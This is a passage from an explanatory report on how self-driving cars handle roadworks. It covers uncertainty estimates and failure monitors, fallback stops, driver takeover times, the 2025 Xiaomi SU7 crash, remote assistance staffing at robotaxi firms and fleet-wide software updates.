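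The average can also hide serious mistakes because no path scores below 4, however bad it is. A model that scored 8 in 19 scenes and 4 in the twentieth, where it drove into a closed lane, would average 7.8, higher than five of the six models compared here.

Simulation lets researchers see what happens when a car follows a path, but some of the results come from faults in the simulator. Hallgarten and colleagues examined 51 ordinary nuPlan scenes in which the planner PDM-Closed scored below 60 per cent. In 20 of them, the simulator started the car in an impossible position or made an object appear suddenly in front of it. In another eight, simulated drivers behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. So in 28 of the 51 scenes, the low score was not clearly the planner's fault.

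The *WZPlanner* test was also run at low speed, so a success rate from it is weak evidence of performance at a freeway taper. BF++ drove at a nominal 8.9 metres per second, or about 20 mph. A car at 65 mph covers more than three times as much road in the same time and needs roughly ten times the distance to brake at the same rate.

BF++ also predicted the path better than the work-zone boundaries on real recordings. Trained on three recorded scenarios and tested on a fourth, it scored 0.99 for the path and only 0.51 to 0.55 for the boundaries. The path in that scenario was probably easy to predict without locating the cones correctly.

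To set the penalty in the worked example, a developer would need to know how often a planner enters closed lanes and how often it refuses open ones. The main scores in all three tests combine these mistakes with other faults, so two planners with the same score could differ greatly in how often they drive towards a work crew.

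## Noticing a limit, then stopping or handing over to a driver

A planner always has a best-scoring path, even when the car has misread the road. To do something safer, such as stopping or alerting a driver, the software also needs to estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

### Hard situations and confident errors

Suppose two self-driving cars approach the same closed ramp at dusk, and the sign is too dirty for either to read. One car's software estimates a 0.5 probability that the ramp is closed, and the other's estimates 0.02. Fallbacks start when estimated uncertainty crosses a threshold, so the first car can slow down or continue to the next ramp. The second car's estimated uncertainty is too low to trigger a fallback, so it takes the closed ramp at normal speed.

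Engineers call this a confident error, and no fallback can correct it because nothing triggers one. Elliot Slade's Waymo may have made such an error in May 2026. He said it sped up after driving through the cones, and a car that had detected a problem would probably have slowed. Waymo has not published the car's uncertainty estimates, so this is a guess.

The probability a network assigns to its own answer is a weak guide to whether the answer is right. Training pushes the network to assign high probabilities to correct answers in scenes like those in its training data. It does not reliably lower the probabilities under distribution shift, when the car meets situations unlike those in the training data. Researchers have therefore looked for other signals.

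### Disagreement among several models

Several models trained on the same task tend to make similar predictions on familiar roads, where the training recordings leave little doubt about what to do. On an unfamiliar road, each model has to extrapolate, and their predictions often differ. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner based on these differences.

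They trained each model on a different random sample of the same expert drives. Given a scene and a possible path, a model outputs log q, the logarithm of how likely the expert would be to drive that path. The uncertainty about the path is the spread of these scores:

u(path) = variance of log q(path | scene) across the models

The planner also uses the scores to choose a path. One version averages them. A more pessimistic version takes the lowest score that any model gives each path, then picks the path whose lowest score is highest. Here is an example with invented scores for a car next to a coned-off lane.

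| Path | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the cones into the empty lane | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 | 14.2 |
| Stay in the slow lane | −3 | −3 | −4 | −3.3 | −4 | 0.2 |

Model A on its own would send the car into the closed lane. The average and the lowest score both favour staying, and a variance of 14.2 could set off an alarm. But if Model C also gave the closed lane −1, all three models would favour that lane and the variance would be zero. This could easily happen if all the models were trained on recordings with hardly any lane closures.

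Filos and colleagues tested the planner on CARNOVEL, a set of tasks they created in the CARLA driving simulator. Every planner learned to drive in one simulated town and was then tested on hills, roundabouts and oddly angled turns that were not in its training. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached the destination without an accident or traffic violation.

| Unfamiliar road | Trips per planner | One model | Several models, average score | Several models, lowest score |
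|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74.3% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Hills | 40 | 70.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |

Using several models helped on all three types of road, but even the best version failed on more than half of the roundabout trips. In 50 crashes collected for each planner, disagreement among the models four seconds before impact was a useful warning, but a single model's uncertainty score was not.

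In another version, the planner requested the right path from an expert whenever the disagreement passed a threshold, and learned from it. Its success rate rose as it collected more of these paths. The expert in these tests was CARLA's autopilot, which could supply a path at once, whereas a person who has to look up and grasp the scene needs several seconds.

### Novelty scores and trained monitors

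Running several large networks in a car takes a lot of computing power. It takes less to monitor the internal values of one network and calculate a novelty score, which measures how unusual those values are compared with the ones it produced in training. Greer and Trivedi instead use a vision-language model to describe scenes so that unusual ones stand out and people can label them. *2COOOL* (2025), a workshop paper on hazards missing from training labels, covers such methods and treats detecting unfamiliar scenes as an open research problem.

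Noticing a limit is hard partly because the unfamiliarity of a scene doesn't reliably predict errors. A truck painted with a mural may get a high novelty score but be easy to avoid. A closed lane of bare asphalt may look like thousands of open lanes in the training data, so the car may treat it as open.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compared novelty scores with monitors trained to recognise a network's failures. They used LaneSegNet, which draws the lanes around a car from its camera images, and counted its output as a failure when the lanes were on average more than half a metre from the real ones. They graded each monitor by the probability that it would give a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

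The best novelty score reached 0.729. A monitor trained on the network's failures, using the network's internal values, reached 0.780. A third monitor, which used only the lanes LaneSegNet drew and their confidence scores, did best at 0.825. Adding the internal values did not clearly improve it.

The result was similar for VAD, an end-to-end planner. Here, a planned path counted as a failure if it was more than two metres from the human driver's on average. A monitor using the network's internal values scored 0.868, while one using the car's motion, route instruction and planned path scored 0.924. These results suggest that a developer can build a fairly good failure monitor without looking inside the network, though untested parts of the network could still contain useful information.

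A score of 0.825 still leaves many errors undetected. When Advani and colleagues discarded the 40 per cent of LaneSegNet's frames (moments of driving) with the highest risk scores, 23.5 per cent of the rest were still failures. The test had 4,439 frames, so about 625 of the roughly 2,660 remaining frames were failures. A car could not stop or call for help at 40 per cent of moments, so in practice the monitor would have to let through many more failures. The researchers also left out frames in which none of the drawn lanes matched a real one, which may include some of the worst errors.

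This kind of monitor may also miss a lane closure, because a frame counts as a success if LaneSegNet draws the lane's painted lines in the right place, even when cones close the lane.

A conflict between the HD map and the sensors is another warning sign, and it is useful because gaps in a network's training data do not affect the stored map. But cones can close a lane without changing the lines that the car compares with the map, so this check can miss the closure.

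### Stopping on a street and on a freeway

A car with no driver has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, although it may call a remote assistant for help. If it stops in its lane on a city street, it blocks traffic, but the drivers behind it are moving slowly and are used to delivery vans and double-parked cars.

A stop in a live freeway lane is much more dangerous. A car travelling at 65 mph has nearly seven times the energy of the same car at 25 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed. The stopping distance at 65 mph is 645 feet, so if a truck hides a stationary robotaxi until the following driver is 400 feet away, that driver has to change lanes or hit it. Near a taper, the neighbouring lane may already be full of merging traffic.

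Stopping inside the closed lane would take the robotaxi out of that traffic but could put it in the path of work vehicles. The robotaxi might also occupy the buffer where other drivers who come through the cones by mistake have room to stop. Stopping on an open shoulder or leaving the freeway before the work zone is usually better, but the car has to notice the problem at the advance warning signs to do either. If it notices only once it is among the cones, driving slowly through to the next exit may be safer than stopping where it is.

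Stopping too readily can also cause problems, as protesters in San Francisco showed in July 2023. The group Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) reports that the car turned on its hazard lights and stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The protest, which Fortune (2023) reports was nicknamed the "Week of Cone", came just before a state hearing on whether the two companies could expand.

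A reporter from Mission Local (2023) followed the group on July 8 as it stopped a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of one street, and later a second Cruise at a nearby intersection. The group stopped about ten cars on its busiest night that week. Members said company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes. Even at that speed, ten stops would block roads for a total of 100 minutes.

Neither company explained to reporters why the cone had this effect. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, but a Waymo spokesperson said its cars don't work that way. A simpler explanation is that a cone on the bonnet stays in front of the car whichever path it could take, so every path appears blocked. Refusing to move with an object against the car is sensible, since the object could be a person, but a human driver would get out and remove the cone.

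Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told KQED that developers make driving software very conservative because a safety violation would be so serious. Wan's research on open-source driving software found that this caution can make a car halt abruptly or stop in the road when it could safely continue.

Neither more nor less caution would have solved all of San Francisco's problems with robotaxis. The city's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which self-driving cars got in the way of rescue operations. Some cars did not move for emergency crews or blocked the driveways of fire stations. Others drove through emergency tape or over fire hoses. If the cars had stopped more readily, they might have avoided the tape, but more of them would have blocked fire engines.

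### How long a driver needs to take over

A Level 3 car can also fall back on the person in the driver's seat. As the system nears a limit, it issues a takeover request, usually with a sound, a light or a vibration. Researchers measure the takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches the limit.

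*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments on Level 2 and higher systems, almost all in driving simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had no reason to hurry.

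| Condition | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| High urgency | 2.25 s |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s |
| No device in the driver's hands | 2.54 s |
| Device in the driver's hands | 3.61 s |

People took over about a second faster the second time they had to do so in an experiment. A driver could therefore take longer in a first real emergency than tests with practised participants suggest. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports an average of only 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, but the people in those cars were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road.

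An average response time is also the wrong basis for a safety margin, because some drivers take far longer than the rest. After first moving the wheel, the driver still has to work out what is happening, find a gap and complete the manoeuvre.

For this reason, researchers recommend time budgets well above the takeover time. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed, the recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Many studies use 7 seconds, but one of them found that drivers still understood the situation poorly after that long. Liang and colleagues compared the recommended budgets with the measured takeover times and found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a further margin of 6 seconds.

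At 65 mph, a car travels about 825 feet in those 8.65 seconds, which is farther than the 780-foot taper that closes a freeway lane at that speed. A car that waited until the first cone to alert its driver would be slightly late. If it alerted the driver at the first advance warning sign instead, the driver would have about 54 seconds. However, drivers may mistake very early requests for false alarms and ignore them.

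Excluding work zones from a Level 3 system's operational design domain does not solve this problem, because the driver must then get through the roadworks but has no more time to take over.

### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on the Deshang Expressway in Anhui province, China, killing the three university students inside. Roadworks had closed part of the road, and traffic had to cross to the opposite carriageway, according to Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, so the driver was responsible for watching the road throughout.

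Xiaomi published a log of the events, which Sun and Zhang (2025), in *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧*, reprinted.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Navigate on Autopilot becomes active, with the car at 116 km/h (72 mph) |
| 22:28:17 | The car warns of mild driver distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car prompts the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow down |
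| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal to 31 per cent |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree to the right and the brake pedal at 38 per cent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier, at about 97 km/h (60 mph) by Xiaomi's estimate |
| 22:44:28 | The automatic emergency call starts |

According to the log, the impact came two to four seconds after the warning. TechNode (2025) gives three seconds at most, and Southern Metropolis Daily's *小米SU7事故后:人机共驾事故责任边界在哪?* (2025) gives about two seconds between detection and impact. A Chinese newspaper report, *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), places the warning about 64 metres before the obstacle. A car at 116 km/h travels almost exactly that far in two seconds, so someone may have calculated the distance from the time. If so, the distance does not independently confirm the two-second figure.

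The driver took over about one second after the warning, much faster than the 2.72-second average in the experiments. If the 64-metre figure is right, she had almost no chance of stopping in time. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 65 metres to stop from 116 km/h, even if the brakes are fully on from the start. After a one-second delay at full speed, it would hit an obstacle 64 metres away at about 83 km/h. Steering might have avoided the barrier, but she would have had to find the temporary route across to the other carriageway, at night, within a second or two.

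TechNode reports that Chinese guidelines from September 2024 suggested at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control. At 116 km/h, a car covers 322 metres in that time, five times the distance in the newspaper report. The system did register the obstacle before the impact, but too late for the warning to be of much use.

A driver who is watching the road can react before a warning, and the log doesn't record when this driver first saw the roadworks. The two earlier alerts suggest that her attention had lapsed at times, but the second came more than seven and a half minutes before the obstacle warning, so it is weak evidence of what she was doing at the end.

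Automatic emergency braking did not make up for the late warning. Xiaomi said the function did not respond to cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals, and TechNode also lists guardrails. Xiaomi had limited the function because braking for such objects could cause false alarms, but this left it little use at roadworks. This version of the SU7 also had no lidar, which could have measured the shape of the barriers in the dark.

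News reports from early April said the police investigation was still open. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 SU7s of the same version (Wu, 2025, *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*). Jiemian News' *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk* reports that the highway assistance in some of them might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle "rare extreme scenarios". Xiaomi sent the cars a software update as the remedy. The problem described in the recall fits the crash, but the description is not an official finding about the cause.

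The crash also led Chinese regulators to tighten the rules for driver assistance, and they were finalising the new rules by July 2025, according to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025). Experts told Southern Metropolis Daily that earlier rules had not settled who was responsible when a system asked a driver to take over and the driver did not respond in time.

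Other changes were meant to help people get out of a crashed car. Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025) reports that the victims' families had asked whether the doors would open after the impact, and that regulators began drafting requirements for door handles. China banned concealed handles on electric cars in 2026. That August, Xiaomi recalled 390,435 SU7s as part of a wider recall over door handles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

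The quickest response to the crash was to display warnings about driver assistance on motorways. They appeared in Anhui, Jiangsu and Zhejiang during a holiday in early April 2025, a week after the crash, according to China News Weekly (2025). Some signs said that there were roadworks ahead and that drivers should switch the assistance off. A driver who follows such a sign takes over before reaching the roadworks, whether or not the car has detected them.

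## What remote assistance can and cannot fix

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, but its software can send a question to a person in a distant office. In remote assistance, that person answers the question or suggests a path, and the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. In remote driving, the person instead steers and brakes the car over a wireless link. Companies also employ roadside crews, who travel to a stuck car and drive it away.

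Most US developers rule out remote driving. Staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck remotely, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The letter is one of seven that companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts after he asked about their remote staff in February 2026.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. It told Markey that its staff can take control only when a car is moving at 2 mph or less, and that the system then limits the car to 10 mph. At that speed, a car would need three minutes to drive out of a closed lane half a mile long.

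Waymo wrote that it had never used remote driving, but it has a similar tool. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Its June recall remedy also let remote staff do more for a car that had entered a freeway work zone.

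### One request from start to finish

Motional, a robotaxi developer, gave Markey the clearest account of how a single request works. If one of its cars meets unusual traffic controls in a pickup area, for example, the car stops and sends a request to Motional's centre in Las Vegas, with information about the scene and a proposed plan. An agent views the scene through the car's exterior cameras and sensors, then approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked area.

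The ADS checks its surroundings again before moving, and does not move if it detects something in the path. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo's cars often keep moving while they wait for a remote agent to answer. Each request goes to a pool of agents, and the system assigns it to one certified for that type of task. The easiest tasks include checking whether a car is clean, and the harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo's letter gives the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds". Waymo added that the automated driving system resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent answers.

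The car can also reject the advice or delay following it. In a Waymo video, a car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter that path. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space and follows a new suggestion for rejoining the road.

### Who answers, and how quickly

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. It gave these figures in both its letter and a public post, *Advice, not control* (2026). They work out to one agent for about 43 cars, but the ratio may have changed since, as Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles.

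About half of Waymo's agents work in the United States and the rest work in the Philippines. The Event Response Team, which handles collisions and speaks to police, is based entirely in the United States.

The table shows where each company's remote staff are and the latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. The figures come from the letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), which adds details from follow-up questions.

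| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median of 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |
| Zoox | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
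| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |

Markey's office argues that these differences expose serious risks, and cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that nobody has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance. When an agent only gives advice, latency is a small part of the wait, because the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer. Using an agent in the Philippines instead of Arizona adds about 0.2 seconds to the signal's round trip, and a car at 65 mph covers 19 feet in that time.

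The office also objects that Waymo's overseas agents hold Philippine driving licences instead of US ones. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules. At roadworks, familiarity with American signs and cones probably matters more than a fifth of a second of delay.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, though it wrote that requests per mile had fallen over time. Motional gave only a breakdown of its remote interactions. About 90 per cent were about unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, but only about 6 per cent were by early 2026, a drop Motional credits to better lane changing and avoidance. The drop is encouraging for roadworks, but percentages without the total number of requests don't show how many still concern obstacles.

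The evidence for China is weaker still. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule. Baidu's Apollo Go operates there, but a required ratio doesn't measure how often its cars need help.

### Asking, and asking early enough

Waymo's remote agents see a scene only after the ADS sends a request. If the ADS makes an error with high confidence, as it may have in Elliot Slade's Waymo, it sends no request and the agents cannot help.

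Staff could watch the cars continuously instead, but this would be expensive. At one person for every three cars, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty at all times. Each person would also have to watch three screens where usually nothing goes wrong, and still notice a wrong turn within seconds.

A car that does ask for help may get the answer too late. At 65 mph, it covers about 950 feet in ten seconds. If it asks at the first cone of a 780-foot taper and keeps its speed, it will be about 170 feet past the end of the taper when the answer arrives. If it asks at the first advance warning sign, 5,140 feet before the restriction, a ten-second answer leaves about 44 seconds to change lanes. On a 25 mph street, the car would cover only about 370 feet in the same ten seconds.

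The car can gain time by slowing down, but slowing sharply in a live freeway lane is itself hazardous. Motional wrote that its remote interactions typically happen when the car is stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo wrote that it does not design requests for real-time collision avoidance. Aurora requires that its trucks stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. These arrangements suit a truck that detects the closure a mile ahead, but they are much less useful to a car already among the cones.

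### When the helper is wrong

In May 2021, a Waymo van stopped at a junction by roadworks in Chandler, Arizona, and requested remote help. The BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* reports that the van, carrying the passenger Joel Johnson, was due to turn right onto a four-lane road where cones closed the right lane. In a statement printed by Autoblog (2021), Waymo said that the van had detected an unusual situation in "an extended work zone" and that the remote team had then given it incorrect guidance.

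CNN's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* uses Johnson's video to describe what happened next. The van made the turn but soon stopped, blocking part of a lane. After four minutes it backed up and blocked more of the road, so other drivers crossed a double yellow line to get past. A construction crew removed a cone in front of it, but the van still didn't move.

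A few minutes later, the van drove off while a Waymo employee was telling Johnson over the audio link that a roadside crew was coming. "Are we moving?" the employee asked. The van stopped among more cones further on. When a roadside worker walked up to it, it drove off again for a short distance before the worker could take over. Johnson reached his destination about 20 minutes late.

Waymo did not explain what was wrong with the advice, so we can't tell how much of the later trouble it caused. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated vehicles at the University of South Carolina, told CNN he was surprised that nobody had ordered the van to stay where it was. The remote staff, the roadside crew and the software were all acting on the van without good coordination.

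A second, simpler error occurred in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, after a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The Waymo then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

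An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash. Waymo had already updated its cars in November 2025 to fix the fault behind its school-bus recall. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

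Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US licence and whether latency was to blame. It seems unlikely that the agent lacked a licence, because the agent was in Michigan and the agents without US licences are in the Philippines. Latency also seems unlikely, because a delay of a fraction of a second can't explain a wrong answer about lights that were flashing and arms that stayed out. The agent may have misread the image or pressed the wrong button, but the NTSB has not determined the cause.

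The office also asked why the car followed the advice, when every company had assured Markey that its cars would reject dangerous suggestions. The car's final check is good at catching a path that would hit something, but in Austin the path was clear and the mistake was about whether the signals were active. The car had requested help because its software could not reliably determine this, so it had little basis for overruling the reply.

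The same can happen at a closed lane. Suppose the software gives a 0.6 probability that a lane is closed, and agents answer such questions correctly 98 times in 100. If an agent replies that the lane is open, the probability that it is closed falls to

(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 0.03

A car that gives its agents' answers this much weight will drive past the cones on an agent's advice, and that will usually be the right decision. In the rare case where the agent is wrong, the collision check won't stop the car, because the asphalt beyond the cones is empty. Waymo could have two agents answer each high-risk question, but this would take longer and require more staff.

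### When many cars ask at once

The staff a company needs depends on how often its cars ask and how long an answer takes. If N cars each send a request every T minutes, and an agent spends s minutes on each, the average number of busy agents is

N × s / T

If 3,000 cars each request help once every two hours, and each request takes one person one minute to handle, the requests keep 3,000 × 1 / 120 = 25 people busy. If each car requested help every ten minutes, the fleet would need 300 people.

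A company needs more agents than this average because requests bunch together. Suppose requests arrive at random, vary in length around an average of one minute, and create enough work to keep 25 agents busy on average. In a standard queueing model, 78 per cent of requests would have to wait if the company had 26 agents, and the average wait across all requests would be 47 seconds. With 30 agents, 25 per cent would wait and the average would fall to 3 seconds.

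The formula also shows that Waymo's staffing is weak evidence of how often its cars need help. Human Progress takes the 70 agents as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input. With one agent for every 43 cars, people can't be driving the fleet remotely. But 70 agents who were never idle could answer a one-minute request from each of 3,000 cars every 43 minutes, or a ten-second request every seven minutes. Actual requests could be much more or less frequent, because agents have idle time and many of the cars are parked at any moment.

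Sudden surges in requests are the hardest to staff for. Suppose 25 of the 70 agents are busy with ordinary requests when 800 cars each send, at the same moment, a request that takes one minute to answer. The other 45 agents would need almost 18 minutes to answer them all.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may send a remote agent a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services.

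The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours of the outage. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for help rose well above usual and agents took longer to answer, which left some cars standing at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park or recall cars.

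Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff retrieved the rest, fewer than 64, and emergency workers moved two cars by hand. Waymo notes that the total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so not all were waits for an agent.

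Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it also acknowledges a backlog of requests for remote assistance. Cars waiting for a response stood in the road and added to the congestion.

Before Waymo explained the delays, Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected every suggestion, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account at least partly supports the last explanation. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car can't act on an agent's answer until the car in front moves, so the order in which agents answer matters as well as the number of agents.

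Smith also objects to the label Level 4. A Level 4 ADS has to reach a safe stopped state without a person's help. If a car instead pauses in a live lane until someone replies, where a human driver would not pause, Smith says Level 3 is arguably the better description.

Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic signals. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that each car there has the information without requesting it. When its agents are too busy, Zoox will withdraw robotaxis from service, bring in more staff or move requests to another centre.

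A freeway closure produces a smaller surge of requests, as one car after another reaches the same cones. The requests would be nearly identical, so an agent who answered the first car could in principle send the same answer to all those behind it. But if that answer were wrong, all of them would receive it.

### Where a remote person helps most

Remote assistance works well when a car has stopped at an ambiguous detour. Suppose a robotaxi on a 25 mph street reaches a barricade with a gap at one side and a handwritten sign that allows residents through. The car can wait at the kerb for thirty seconds, with little inconvenience to the passenger, while a remote agent reads the sign, sees that the passenger's address is just beyond the barricade, and draws a path through the gap.

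Reading signs is a good task for a person, since even specialised software often failed on small signs in the ROADWork tests. A person can also tell whether a worker is waving traffic through or greeting a colleague. Aurora gives an "unusual road closure" as its example of a situation that benefits from human judgment.

Remote staff can also help after a car enters a closed area by mistake, if the car has detected the mistake and stopped. They can ask the work crew or the police which way is clear, then suggest a slow route out. If the car rejects every route, or has stopped where any movement is risky, a roadside crew has to fetch it. On a freeway, the roadside crew must first get through the traffic caused by the closure.

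### Rules for remote staff

In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office found that the United States has no general federal standards for remote assistance. Zoox is a partial exception because its robotaxis run under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and was preparing a bill on where remote staff work, their qualifications, latency and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In July, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

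California regulates remote staff more closely. Under a 2024 state law, AB 1777, companies must keep a dedicated phone line for emergency services and enable a remote human operator to immobilise a car. Smith had expected someone to give that command in Chandler. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains how the DMV built the law into its new rules. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

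The new rules also require companies to report every "vehicle immobilization", including how long the car stood still and what staff tried before someone drove it. The term covers a stop in a live traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then leaves on an agent's advice does not count. More than 96 per cent of the stops that Waymo logged during the power cut would therefore not have required an immobilisation report to the DMV.

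## What fleet-wide updates can and cannot fix

A remote agent's answer usually helps one car at one place, while a fleet-wide update changes every car an operator runs. A company that learns from one mistake at a row of cones could in principle prevent that mistake everywhere. Waymo updated its fleet after its cars passed stopped school buses in 2025, and again after a car drove into floodwater in April 2026, but both problems came back.

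### Restrictions, map edits and new software

A route restriction limits where, when or in what weather the cars may drive. A map edit changes the stored map of a particular road or lane. A software release changes how the cars perceive, predict or plan. The examples in the table come from Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA.

| Update | Usual time | Example | What the company has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
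| Route restriction | Hours | Weather limits for 3,791 cars on the day of a flood | When or where the danger is likely |
| Map edit | Minutes to days | Map changes for the same cars on the same day | The exact place |
| Software release | Weeks | A school-bus fix that reached the first cars within 6 days of approval and the last after 18 | The cause, and whether the change works |

Restrictions are fast because engineers can impose them before they know what went wrong. Waymo stopped freeway driving the day after seven of its cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area, but took another four weeks to start installing new software. Restrictions also reduce service, and the company has to describe the danger in terms that a computer can apply in advance. A ban on all freeways is easy to apply, but a ban on freeways with a closed lane requires an up-to-date list of closures.

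Waymo released the school-bus fix as a "hotfix", outside its normal schedule. Ordinary releases can take longer. One dated August 20, 2025, did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's school-bus recall report.

### From one car's report to every car's map

Suppose a robotaxi detects a new row of cones at 10 pm. It sends the operator's server a short report with the position, the time, the type of object and perhaps a few images. The server matches the position to a lane in the map and checks for reports from other cars. When the evidence is strong enough, an automatic rule or an employee marks the lane closed, usually with an expiry time. The other cars download the edit and route around the lane.

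Because many single alarms are false, the operator may wait for three reports before it closes a lane to the whole fleet. If one of its cars passes every ten minutes, the edit comes at least 20 minutes after the first report. During an eight-hour closure, the edit doesn't help the first three cars but helps about 45 later ones. On a quiet road with one car every two hours, only four cars pass in that time, and only the last one benefits. The operator could reduce this delay by responding to the first report with a milder instruction, such as to slow down and look for cones.

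A fleet-wide update about a closure depends on a car recognising it. A car that misses the cones and drives down the closed lane sends no report, and its trip record may look like evidence that the lane is open. The fleet can also miss a reopening. If every car avoids a closed ramp, none will drive up it and find that the crew has left, although cars passing on the freeway may see that the barrier is gone.

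### How developers test a release

Engineers usually first test a fix on the drive that went wrong. They feed the recorded sensor data to the new software and check whether it now recognises the closure and chooses another path. Like other open-loop tests, this replay stops being realistic once the new software acts differently from the original car, such as by braking before the cones.

In a closed-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic reacts when the car swerves or brakes (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can also change the spacing of the cones, make it night or put a truck in the way. But a fix that works in simulation may fail on the road if the simulated cones or drivers are unrealistic.

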